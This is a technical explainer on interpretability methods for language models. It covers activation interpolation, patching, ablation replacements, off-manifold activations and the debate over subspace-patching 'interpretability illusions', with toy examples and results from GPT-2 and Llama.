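Small changes at each layer can add up to a sharp step, as in the following toy example. Let s be a point's position between the two endpoints, and suppose that each layer changes s to 3s² − 2s³. This leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 fixed and moves every other point slightly towards the nearer endpoint. After five layers, a point at 0.4 has moved to 0.03 and one at 0.6 to 0.97. Each layer is smooth, but together they increase the slope at the midpoint from 1 to about 7.6. Shinkle describes the same kind of movement in GPT-2 Large, where evenly spaced points drift towards the two reference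 prompts and away from the boundary.

The MLPs were also most sensitive to their inputs at the boundary, and more of their units switched between positive and negative output there. Shinkle mentions earlier work that found low sensitivity on the training data in other networks, and raises the possibility that activations leave the natural region at boundaries. The experiment did not test this.

On the present evidence, a jump in the output before the softmax shows that later layers sort activations into groups. It does not show that the points in between are unnatural, because genuine but ambiguous prompts might also lie on a boundary between groups. A smooth curve does not show that a path is natural either, since untrained networks give nearly straight curves for any pair of endpoints. A better test would compare the curve for the straight line with the curve for real prompts that shift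 gradually from one answer to the other. If both curves jump, the jump is not caused by following a straight line.

### Edits of equal size

A dispute in 2024 showed that the distance an edit moves an activation is, by itself, a poor predictor of the edit's effect, though one might expect distance to matter most if plateaus surround natural activations.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks trained to describe an activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, and to rebuild the activation from them. The rebuilt vector does not exactly match the original. According to Giglemiani and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found that inserting the rebuilt vector changed the next-token probabilities more than inserting random vectors at the same distance from the original. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the same pattern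 for cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text.

The comparison is fair only if random vectors are a sensible baseline. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and its natural activations vary far more along some directions than others. A random vector spreads its length evenly over all 768 dimensions, including many that the later layers may hardly use. An SAE's error might do more damage simply because more of it lies along directions the model uses.

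Lee and Heimersheim, in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, introduced a more realistic baseline, and the KL divergence caused by SAE errors no longer looked pathologically high compared with it. This result shows only that other plausible edits of the same size can do comparable damage, not that the errors are harmless.

They also found a flaw in Heimersheim's earlier experiment on sensitive directions, which had suggested that moving towards another real activation changes the output sooner than moving towards a random one. The earlier baseline, as Lee (2024) explains, obtained its directions by subtracting the original activation from a target, so every edit also removed some of the original. If the two vectors have equal norms and cosine similarity ρ, the share of the edit's squared length that goes into removing the original is

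(1 − ρ)/2

At ρ = 0, that is half of it. Two sets of targets can therefore have different effects just because one set is more similar to the starting activation. In a note later added to the original report, Heimersheim said that baseline effects might explain much of the difference.

The same problem may affect part of the study by Giglemiani and colleagues, who also defined directions by subtraction. They built synthetic activations from SAE latents, then moved real activations towards synthetic, real and random targets in steps of 0.5 (a typical activation has a norm of about 56). The steepest change came after 41 steps on average for real targets and 52 for covariance-matched random ones. For synthetic targets, it came after 50 steps when the latents matched real ones only in how often and how strongly they were active, and after 43 when the angles between latents also matched.

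When used as starting points, even the better-matched synthetic activations had plateaus no flatter than those of random vectors, and the others had steeper ones. Combining realistic latents at realistic angles was enough to imitate a natural activation as a target but not as a starting point. The SAE's reconstruction error explained very little of this difference from natural activations.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of a sparse autoencoder (SAE)'s error vector and more than 90% of the error's norm. The remainder may include error that the SAE introduces. SAE error is therefore partly systematic, so a random vector of the same length doesn't reproduce its structure.

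### Interpolated inputs that still make sense

Some interpolated states produce reasonable behaviour. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) interpolated between input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The model received almost none of the points between "apples" and "bananas" during training.

When Llama 3 8B was asked whether an item interpolated between apples and bananas was red, its answer moved smoothly from yes to no. When asked whether the item was a fruit, the model answered yes throughout. Asked to repeat the word, it produced only tokens related to apples and bananas, which suggests that the path did not run through some third word. Similarly, the model always classified an item interpolated between "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, but said it meowed on only part of the path.

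Marro and colleagues find the colour question more telling. Near the middle of the path, Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral, and to some extent Gemma 2, gave green as the most common colour, which they take as evidence that these models represent a fruit between the two. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require the models to represent such a fruit, is that green is a plausible second choice for both fruits and comes first when the favourites, red and yellow, are both weakened. For example, if the logits for red, green and yellow are 4, 3 and 0 for apples and 0, 3 and 4 for bananas, and each changes linearly along the path, then the logits at the midpoint are 2, 3 and 2, and green has 58% of the probability among the three.

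Another experiment gave tokens a fractional "duration", which scales the weight attention places on them and has no counterpart in ordinary text. Llama 3 was asked how many fruits were mentioned in a sentence in which "apple" appeared four times. As the duration of those words shrank, its answer fell from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1, although all four words were still in the sentence. Across 200 counting tasks and six models, changing the duration produced an average of 2.9 distinct answers per task.

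Orderly answers show that an unfamiliar input need not cause a breakdown and that the output can vary in a way people can interpret, but they don't show that the model's internal states were natural. Janiak and colleagues found sharp jumps, which may be explained by the different kinds of pairs the two studies interpolated between. Marro and colleagues chose objects with shared properties for their larger test of 50 pairs, and Janiak and colleagues also found nearly straight curves for similar prompts. Smooth behaviour between apples and bananas is therefore weak evidence about lines between unrelated activations or lines drawn deeper in the network.

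## How patching creates combinations that never occur naturally

Interpolating between two points of a convex region never leaves the region, but patching between them can. Grant and colleagues prove this for a solid disc. Suppose that an activation has only two coordinates, and that the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r centred on zero. One prompt produces the activation (r, 0) and another produces (0, r), both on the disc's edge. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

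√(r² + r²) = r√2

If natural activations fill a disk of radius r centered at the origin, either coordinate can be as high as r, but only when the other is zero. Patching can combine these two maximum values into the point (r, r), which is 41% farther from the origin than the disk's edge, although both values come from real runs.

A patched point with first coordinate u₁ and second coordinate v₂ lies outside the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² > r². Many swaps stay inside the disc. For example, copying the first coordinate the other way, from (0, r) into (r, 0), gives the centre, (0, 0). If both activations are uniformly random points of the disc, only about 9% of patched points fall outside it. The proof therefore shows that a researcher who patches enough pairs will eventually leave the region, but not that a typical patch does.

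### Which regions survive every swap

Grant and colleagues call a region patch-closed if swapping any set of coordinates between any two of its points always gives another of its points. They prove that a region M in d dimensions is patch-closed exactly when

M = I₁ × I₂ × … × I_d

where Iᵢ is the set of values that coordinate i takes anywhere in the region. In such a product, every combination of allowed values is present, so a swap can't produce a new one. The converse takes slightly more work. Pick any combination of allowed values. For each coordinate, some natural activation has the chosen value there. Start with the activation that has the right first coordinate, copy in the second coordinate from the activation that has the right second one, and so on. Each step is a patch, so if the region is patch-closed, the final result is in the region too.

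If the region is also convex, each Iᵢ is an interval and the product is an axis-aligned hyper-rectangle, a box with its edges parallel to the axes. Swaps can produce points outside balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes. According to the paper's main text, this happens for every shape except an axis-aligned box, but that is true only of convex shapes. For example, swapping coordinates between corners of the square with coordinates ±1 always gives one of the same four corners. A network that stored two unrelated yes-or-no facts in two coordinates could have a region like this if its inputs included all four combinations.

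Whether a region is patch-closed depends on the choice of axes. A square standing on one corner is not patch-closed, but turning the axes by 45 degrees makes it so. DAS learns the directions to patch along, so it might find directions in which the region is a box, if any exist. A disc has no such directions because it looks the same from every angle.

### Two coordinates that move together

The theorem requires any value of one coordinate to be able to occur with any values of the others, and correlated coordinates usually violate this. Take two coordinates with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The activations (2, 2) and (−2, −2) are both fairly ordinary, but patching the first coordinate from one to the other gives (2, −2). The difference between the two coordinates has a natural standard deviation of

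√(2(1 − 0.9)) ≈ 0.45

and at the patched point this difference is 4, or nearly nine standard deviations. It is like giving someone one leg from a much taller person: both lengths are common, but nobody has that pair.

Randomly chosen pairs of prompts are less extreme. If the prompts are independent, so are the two coordinates of the patched activation. Each coordinate keeps its usual mean and spread, so checking them one at a time would reveal nothing unusual, but their correlation drops from 0.9 to 0. If the coordinates are Gaussian, the difference between them is more than three natural standard deviations from zero in 34% of patched activations, compared with 0.3% of natural ones.

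### From one neuron to a whole vector

Patching a single neuron swaps one coordinate, so the theorem applies directly. Patching a subspace swaps coordinates in a rotated basis. Patching no directions leaves the activation unchanged, and patching all of them copies the whole vector. The mismatch arises when the patch replaces only some of the directions.

A mean-difference patch adds the vector μ_A − μ_B, the mean activation of class A minus that of class B, to an activation from class B. This shifts the class-B activations so that their mean matches class A's, but it doesn't change the shape of their distribution. The patched activations look like class A only if the two distributions already had the same shape. Grant and colleagues construct an example in which class A consists of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference in means is (0.5,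 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5). Neither belongs to class A, and the first has −0.5 in a coordinate where every natural activation has 0 or 1.

Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction involves only one prompt. The reconstruction combines features that were active on that prompt, but it lacks whatever the SAE's latents failed to capture. Later layers normally receive the captured and uncaptured parts together.

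Copying a whole vector into another prompt avoids these problems at the patched position, but the vector then conflicts with the rest of the network's state. This happens, for example, when a Louvre activation is patched into the Colosseum prompt after attention has already copied information about the Colosseum to later positions. If we treat the activations at all positions as one long vector, patching one position is a subspace patch on that vector, so the theorem applies again. Patching every position at the same layer would remove the conflict, but the later layers would then repeat the run on the other prompt.

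Patching the output of one component creates a similar mismatch within a single position. The residual stream bypasses the component and still carries information from the original prompt, so the next layer receives the sum of this stream and the patched output.

### How far three common methods stray

The theorem does not establish how large the divergence is in practice. Grant and colleagues measured it for three methods by pairing each edited activation with a natural one it was supposed to resemble.

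| Method | Model and layer plotted | Sample | Natural counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Llama 3 8B Instruct, layer 10 | 100 contexts, 4 token positions each | The entity or attribute activation that the edit should reproduce |
| SAE reconstruction | Llama 3 8B Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 activations | The activation that the SAE received |
| Boundless DAS | A Llama-based model, at the layer used in the original experiment | 1,000 activations | Natural activations with the variable values that the patch should produce |

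The mean-difference experiment repeats one by Feng and Steinhardt (2024) on how models keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity. Boundless DAS is a version of DAS that also learns how many directions to patch.

Grant and colleagues plotted the edited and natural activations along the top two principal components of the combined set, the directions in which it varied most. The two groups visibly differed for all three methods. Grant and colleagues also computed the L2 distance between edited and natural activations, and the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) between the two sets, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. Because even two samples of natural activations differ, they used the EMD between two natural sets as a baseline. The EMD between edited and natural activations was higher. They present the distances in charts and do not give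 the values in the text.

EMD tests more directly than L2 distance whether edited activations are natural. An edited activation can be far from its own counterpart and still coincide with another natural activation, which raises the L2 distance without making the vector unnatural. But a high EMD does not prove that the vectors are unnatural, because it would also be high if every edited activation were natural and some kinds were far more common than usual.

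The charts are also a poor basis for ranking the methods, because the layers and tasks differ and the EMD is in the raw units of the activations. For mean-difference patching, the chart gives the average EMD over all layers, while the plot shows only layer 10, which had the lowest EMD. However, Grant and colleagues found that EMD did not always match how different the two groups looked in such plots. They conclude that divergence is common but do not treat it as evidence that the methods' findings are wrong. Whether the findings are wrong depends on how the later layers process the divergent activations.

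### Choosing a replacement for ablation

In ablation, the researcher can replace an activation with any value, including one that no run has produced. Zero is the crudest choice, but the mean can also be such a value. On the loop of weekdays, the mean of the seven equally spaced points is the empty centre. Rotating the loop by one day gives the same seven points, so their mean can't move, and the centre is the only point that the rotation leaves in place.

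The mean also depends on which prompts the researcher averages. If half of them have the answer Monday and the rest are spread evenly over the other six days, the mean lies 42% of the way from the centre to Monday. It is then closer to Monday than to the other days, but still not close to any day.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes how Meng and colleagues (2022) corrupted a prompt by adding Gaussian noise to its input embeddings, then patched parts of the clean run back in. Token replacement instead swaps a word in the prompt for another, so that both runs start from real text. Grant and colleagues credit Zhang and Nanda (2024) with indirect evidence, from attention patterns, that adding noise produces divergent activations.

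Researchers can also replace a component's output with noise that has the right mean and standard deviation in each dimension. Like random patching, this discards the correlations between dimensions. If the real activations lie on a circle, the noise clusters around the empty centre, and only about 15% of samples come within 10% of the correct radius.

The choice of replacement matters more in some experiments than in others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared four replacements in GPT-2 small while looking for backup attention heads, which take over when others stop working. (An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel in an attention block.) It used the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which consists of the sentences about Mary and John from Li and Janson's test. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with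 resampled values, 0.70 with Gaussian noise and 0.75 with means, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's own method, which ranks heads conditionally, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four, so the ranking method affected the score more than the replacement did.

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model learned from examples in its prompt to give sums that were one too high. Replacing the output of certain heads made it return to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or the heads' output on a matching prompt with correct sums.

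At the other extreme, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested circuits by ablating all the connections outside them. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is supposed to do a task by itself. Replacing the signals on the ablated connections with zeros cut accuracy to below 0.4% in models with 410 million or more parameters, while replacing them with their means left it at 14% to 68%. The paper attributes the collapse to zeroing 71% to 95% of the connections, which it says takes activations off the data manifold. But the same models kept 35% to 90% accuracy when zeros replaced the outputs of source components instead of the signals on individual connections. The value zero therefore can't fully explain the collapse, and the number or arrangement of zeros must matter too.

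One of the paper's findings also depended on which replacement values were used. With resampled values, circuits in every model did slightly better on the group of inputs they came from than on other groups. This advantage was not statistically significant with means, and it disappeared with zeros. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and did not reflect real specialisation.

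### Resampling and optimised constants

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, uses resampling as a strict test of an explanation. If a component is irrelevant to a task, you should be able to replace its value with any value it takes on other inputs. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, say this resampling is meant to keep tests on-distribution. Grant and colleagues, however, list causal scrubbing among methods that intentionally introduce divergent activations. Both descriptions can be right, because each inserted value is natural for its own component but the combination may never occur naturally.

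*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found this requirement much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, and used means instead. It acknowledges objections from 2022 that means take a model out of distribution in an unprincipled way, affect performance unpredictably and remove variation the model may need, but considers the loss from using them not so bad. It also notes that patching between paired prompts overlooks a component that is essential to the task but has the same value in both prompts. Replacing that component with its mean over many prompts can reveal that it matters.

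The stricter test is not necessarily better, because resampled values can cause spoofing, which gives later layers false information about the input. A circuit might fail causal scrubbing because of spoofing rather than because it lacks an important component.

Li and Janson's optimal ablation reduces this problem, but it chooses the constant that does the least damage, which need not be close to a natural activation. The method also inherits the limits of the researcher's measure of damage. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) jointly fitted constants for all the components outside a circuit to make the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's as closely as possible. The benefits varied with the circuit and the task, and a close match did not ensure that the circuit made the same mistakes as the model.

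### Interactions between patched and unpatched parts

Even with a perfectly natural replacement, the effect of a patch depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare two ways of testing a component M with a clean prompt a and a corrupted prompt b. In noising, the researcher runs the model on a and inserts M's value from b. In denoising, the researcher runs it on b and inserts M's value from a. If Y is the output measure, the two effects are

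noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a with M from b)

denoising effect = Y(b with M from a) − Y(b)

The difference between them is the interaction effect:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a with M from b) − Y(b with M from a) + Y(b)

Two of these four runs are natural and two are mixtures. If the component and the rest of the network contributed separately to the output, the interaction would be zero and both tests would give the same result.

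Noising and denoising often rank attention heads differently. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a subject–verb agreement task, where the prompts in a pair differ by a single word. On IOI, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it used three different new names. With new names, it was only 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. The head with the largest denoising effect in GPT-2 small raised the correct name's logit by 2.58 relative to the wrong one, but its noising effect was only 0.29, the twelfth largest.

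Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the interaction:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (maximum curvature)

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and the curvature measures how far the later layers' response is from linear. Interactions can therefore be larger when the prompts differ more. The mixed states also tend to be less natural in that case, so it is easy to confuse large interactions with unnatural states.

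Interactions and off-manifold states can nevertheless occur without each other. In the disc example, suppose the output is the sum of the two coordinates. The natural points (r, 0) and (0, r) both give r, while the mixtures (r, r) and (0, 0) give 2r and 0. The interaction is r − 2r − 0 + r = 0, although (r, r) is outside the disc. Now suppose two yes-or-no features occur naturally in all four combinations, and the output is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. If both are present in a and absent in b, the interaction is 1, even though no state is off-manifold. Vaidyanathan and colleagues likewise separate interactions from problems with how researchers construct an intervention.

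An experiment on GPT-2 small gives some evidence that interactions do not come mainly from unnatural replacement values. It measured interactions between pairs of early MLPs on a task whose answer must be a later year than the one in the prompt. The replacements were either means, which reportedly no input produces, or values from a matching prompt. For all six pairs, the interaction had the same sign and a similar size with both kinds of replacement. The comparison can't rule out an effect of mismatched context, which both kinds create.

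On IOI, replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small with their values from a prompt with new names lowered the correct name's advantage by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads in the known IOI circuit did more damage, lowering it by 4.75. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, but push towards the wrong name when the circuit's heads hold values from another prompt. Mismatch might help to explain this, since replacing all the heads takes their values from the same prompt and perhaps makes the state more consistent. The experiment does not test this explanation, and ordinary interactions could produce the same pattern.

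Choosing closer prompts reduces the interactions and probably the mismatch, but it can also hide part of the mechanism. When the corrupted IOI prompt only swaps the two names, one name still appears twice, so heads that respond to the repetition behave similarly in both runs. All four of the circuit's induction heads, which help to detect repeated names, then rank outside the top 26 by noising effect. When the corrupted prompt instead uses three new names with no repetition, one of those heads ranks second.

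## When an off-manifold patch misleads and when it is harmless

A patched activation can lie outside the natural region without making the experiment's conclusion wrong. It can mislead when the patch produces the expected output through a mechanism the network never uses on ordinary inputs, because a researcher who checks only the output would count the result as confirmation. Grant and colleagues constructed a network in which this happens, and it is small enough to check by hand.

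### The right answer from the wrong unit

The network passes an activation (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) to three units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations, labelled A1, A2, B1 and B2 in the table. These four vectors are the same as in the earlier example of mean-difference patching, so the shift from class B to class A is again (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

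| Activation | Values | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 + shift | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 + shift | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The shift moves both class-B activations into class A, so it fully succeeds by the usual standard. However, the shifted B1 gets its whole score from unit 3, which is zero on all four natural activations. Units 1 and 2, which identify class A on natural inputs, stay at zero. Unit 3 is therefore a hidden pathway, and we can't learn from the correct label how the network normally recognises class A.

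Grant and colleagues conclude that the patch crosses the decision boundary only by activating this pathway, which is true of B1 but not of B2. The shifted B2 sets unit 1 to 0.25 and the others to zero, as A1 does, so any computation that depends only on these units gives the same output for both. The shifted B2 is off-manifold at one layer, where no natural activation has 0.5 in the fourth coordinate, but natural at the next. Its label still depends partly on class B, because half of B2's fourth coordinate remains after the shift and unit 1 would be zero without it.

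Adding the same vector to two members of the same class is therefore misleading in one case and much less harmful in the other. A success rate of 100% would not show this difference. Grant and colleagues suggest checking which ReLU units are active as one safeguard, and here that check would flag B1 and pass B2.

### Testing the projection check

Their other safeguard is to project the patched activation onto the convex hull of class A, which moves it to the nearest point in the hull. With only two natural activations, the hull is the line segment between them, the points (α, 1−α, 1, 0) with α from 0 to 1. The nearest point to the shifted B1 is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where unit 3 and the score are both zero. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the original effect came from divergence.

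However, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) is also the average of A1 and A2, and the network does not put it in class A. Unit 1 receives 0.375 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0, and unit 2 receives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Because the average of two genuine class-A activations fails the check, failing it is poor evidence against a patch. The shifted B2 projects onto the same point and also loses its label, although its effect on the three units was natural.

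Along the segment, the score is 0.5 − α for α below 0.5 and 0.5α − 0.25 for α above 0.5. It falls to zero at the midpoint, then rises again. Units 1 and 2 each respond to one kind of class-A activation, and an equal mixture of the two kinds activates neither. The convex hull includes that mixture, just as it includes the empty middle of the loop of weekdays. Moving the patched activation to the nearest natural class-A activation would not be a better check, because the result would be class A regardless of what the patch did.

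In Grant and colleagues' example, the activity of unit 3 still shows that a hidden pathway can produce the expected label, and the projection adds little to this evidence.

### A change that appears only in some contexts

A dormant behavioural change is a perturbation that leaves behaviour alone in the contexts a researcher tests and alters it in others. To illustrate this, Grant and colleagues extended the network with a number c that comes from the context and with three output scores:

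A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + c − 1

The network outputs the letter with the highest score, and ties go to the earlier letter. For the shifted B1, unit 3 is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network therefore outputs A when c is at most 0.75 and C when c is larger.

Direct arithmetic shows that natural activations need a higher c to give class C than the paper's threshold of 1. For A1, unit 3 is zero, so C scores c − 1 and wins only if c exceeds 1.25. The threshold is the same for B1 and B2, and it is 1.5 for A2. The patched activation therefore produces an answer that no natural activation would for any c above 0.75 and up to 1.25, a range twice as wide as the one in the paper.

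A researcher who tested the patch only at c = 0 would see it work without any problem. The problem comes from unit 3, which adds to the scores for both class A and class C. The shifted B2 doesn't have this problem. Its unit values are the same as A1's, so its threshold is also 1.25.

Grant and colleagues point out that ruling out dormant changes would mean testing every possible context, which nobody can do. They recommend testing patches in varied contexts and reporting any divergence that might affect later computation.

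### A direction that works when the whole layer does not

An earlier dispute about GPT-2 concerned a hidden pathway. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argued that subspace patching can create an "interpretability illusion" by combining two directions that have no effect separately. Suppose these are orthogonal unit vectors, d and e. Activations from the two prompts differ along d, but d does not affect later computation, so patching along it alone has no effect on the output. The direction e does affect later computation, but it is dormant, meaning that natural activations do not vary along it. Both prompts therefore have the same value along e, and patching along it alone leaves the activation unchanged.

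Now patch along v = (d + e)/√2. Let Δ = d·(h_c − h_o) be the difference along d between the counterfactual activation h_c and the original h_o. Since they do not differ along e, their difference along v is Δ/√2, and the patched activation is

h = h_o + (Δ/√2)v = h_o + (Δ/2)(d + e)

Later layers ignore the movement along d but respond to the movement along e, where natural activations never move. The patch turns a difference along d into a movement half as large along e. In general, if the patched direction is cos α parts d and sin α parts e, a difference of Δ along d moves the activation by Δ·cos α·sin α along e. This movement is largest at 45 degrees, where the direction has equal parts of d and e.

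Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and then outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the input 5 into the input 1 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5. Copying only h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is again 5. Both patched activations are off-manifold, because natural ones have h₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₃. Copying h₃ is harmless because the output ignores h₁, so it doesn't matter that h₁ no longer equals h₃. The first patch is misleading because it changes the output through h₂, which is zero for every natural input.

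Their main experiment used GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on information about the order of the names, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to pick the right one. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but did not seem to contribute significantly. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP's hidden activation and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, which should make the model favour the wrong name.

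| What the patch replaced | Correct name's logit advantage removed | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the MLP's output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden activation of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that three of the later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
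| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP activation removed nearly half of the correct name's advantage, but patching the entire activation slightly increased it. The whole-layer patch inserts a vector from a real prompt, so dormant directions keep their usual values. Patching a single direction can give them unusual values. In the residual stream, patching the direction still worked after Makelov and colleagues removed its ignored part, and patching the whole vector also worked.

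The most persuasive evidence comes from a control in which Makelov and colleagues fed the residual stream into an MLP with random weights. They used DAS to find a direction in its hidden activation, patched along it, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This reduced the correct name's advantage even more than the original direction did. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, although it passes on differences already in the residual stream. Whether such a direction exists therefore seems to depend on where the layer is, not on what it has learned. Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components, but they demonstrated them in only two tasks.

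### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard the results as discoveries about distributed representations and consider the experimental evidence weak.

One objection to the test of removing the ignored part of a direction is that it would reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. Wu and colleagues apply the test to that direction, (0, 0, 1) in the toy network, which splits into an ignored part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a used part (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along the used part from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, which is 20% of the intended change.

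However, the patching formula requires a vector of length one, and the used part has a length of 0.45. Scaled up to length one, it gives an output of 5 and keeps 100% of the effect. (This contradicts a footnote in the reply, which claims that rescaling would make the loss bigger.) The allegedly illusory direction keeps 40% of the effect without rescaling and also keeps 100% with it. The output here is a single number, so the used parts of all directions that affect it differ only in length and sign. The objection therefore fails as stated, but the test can't tell the two directions apart in this network, so it doesn't work as a general definition of an illusion.

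Wu and colleagues also argue that natural activations usually vary along ignored directions, so a faithful direction may well contain an ignored part. This seems right, so the size of that part alone is not enough reason to reject a patch. They also say that interchange interventions produce natural activations by construction, but this holds only when the interventions copy whole vectors, as (3, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 5) show.

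It is also ambiguous which direction in the toy network carries x. If (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes one of the axes, the other two can be chosen so that one has no effect on the output and the other is dormant, meaning that natural activations never vary along it. The "illusory" direction then looks like the obvious carrier of x, and (0, 0, 1) becomes a mixture of the other two axes. Wu and colleagues consider both descriptions of the network legitimate. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy case, but argue that the same change of axes in GPT-2 would mix activations from different components, which appear to do different jobs. The toy network shows how the mechanism works, but the evidence for an illusion has to come from GPT-2.

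Wu and colleagues point out that patching the MLP direction in GPT-2 switched only 4.2% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% right without intervention. They interpret this as a failure to find anything relevant. They add that logit measures can exaggerate an effect, since a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50% but doesn't change the answer. In this experiment, however, GPT-2 strongly favored the correct name before the patch. The name's average logit advantage was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of that leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1. The model became much less confident but rarely changed its answer, which Makelov and colleagues say is about what one should expect from patching a single component when several contribute to the same signal.

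The two groups' measurements agree. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, DAS switched about 4% of answers in the layer-8 MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They concluded that MLP activations carry almost no information about name order. If so, a researcher would have been misled by the 46.7% figure but not by the share of answers switched.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of the other task, factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts, for example to change the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may not work for any other facts. This criticism does not apply to the name task, where the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

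The reply does not overturn the claim that a learned direction can have a sizeable effect in a layer that contributes little or nothing as a whole. It is much less clear how often this leads researchers to wrong conclusions, and that depends on whether they also patch the whole layer.

### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain such results more generally. They prove that if a state is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole, to first order (ignoring the curvature of the network's response). A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. On this approximation, the rest of GPT-2's layer-8 MLP must contribute about −55%, since the direction contributes 46.7% and the whole −8%.

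An example from Grant and colleagues shows the cancellation exactly. Let the output be

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and suppose that h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so that together they contribute nothing. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the latter into the former produces (1, 3, 1, 1), for which y = −1. That is exactly what the other input gives, although h₃ and h₄, which determine the output on natural inputs, have not changed. Copying h₁ and h₂ together leaves y at 1.

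Grant and colleagues doubt that such perfectly balanced pairs are common in real networks. Makelov and colleagues likewise think it unlikely that the MLP contains two meaningful signals that cancel. The additive result can't settle this, because zero can always be written as the sum of two opposite numbers. The random-weights control is better evidence, since it produced a similar direction without any learned signals in the MLP.

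Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to how researchers train the directions. DAS commonly uses a cross-entropy objective, which keeps rewarding a patch for making the desired answer more probable, even beyond what the network would produce without the patch. They tested this on the last residual-stream state before the output, where copying the whole state exactly reproduces the effect of changing the input. On a film-review task in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single direction trained this way had three times that effect. When they changed only the objective, to target the natural effect, the results came close to that effect across fourteen models.

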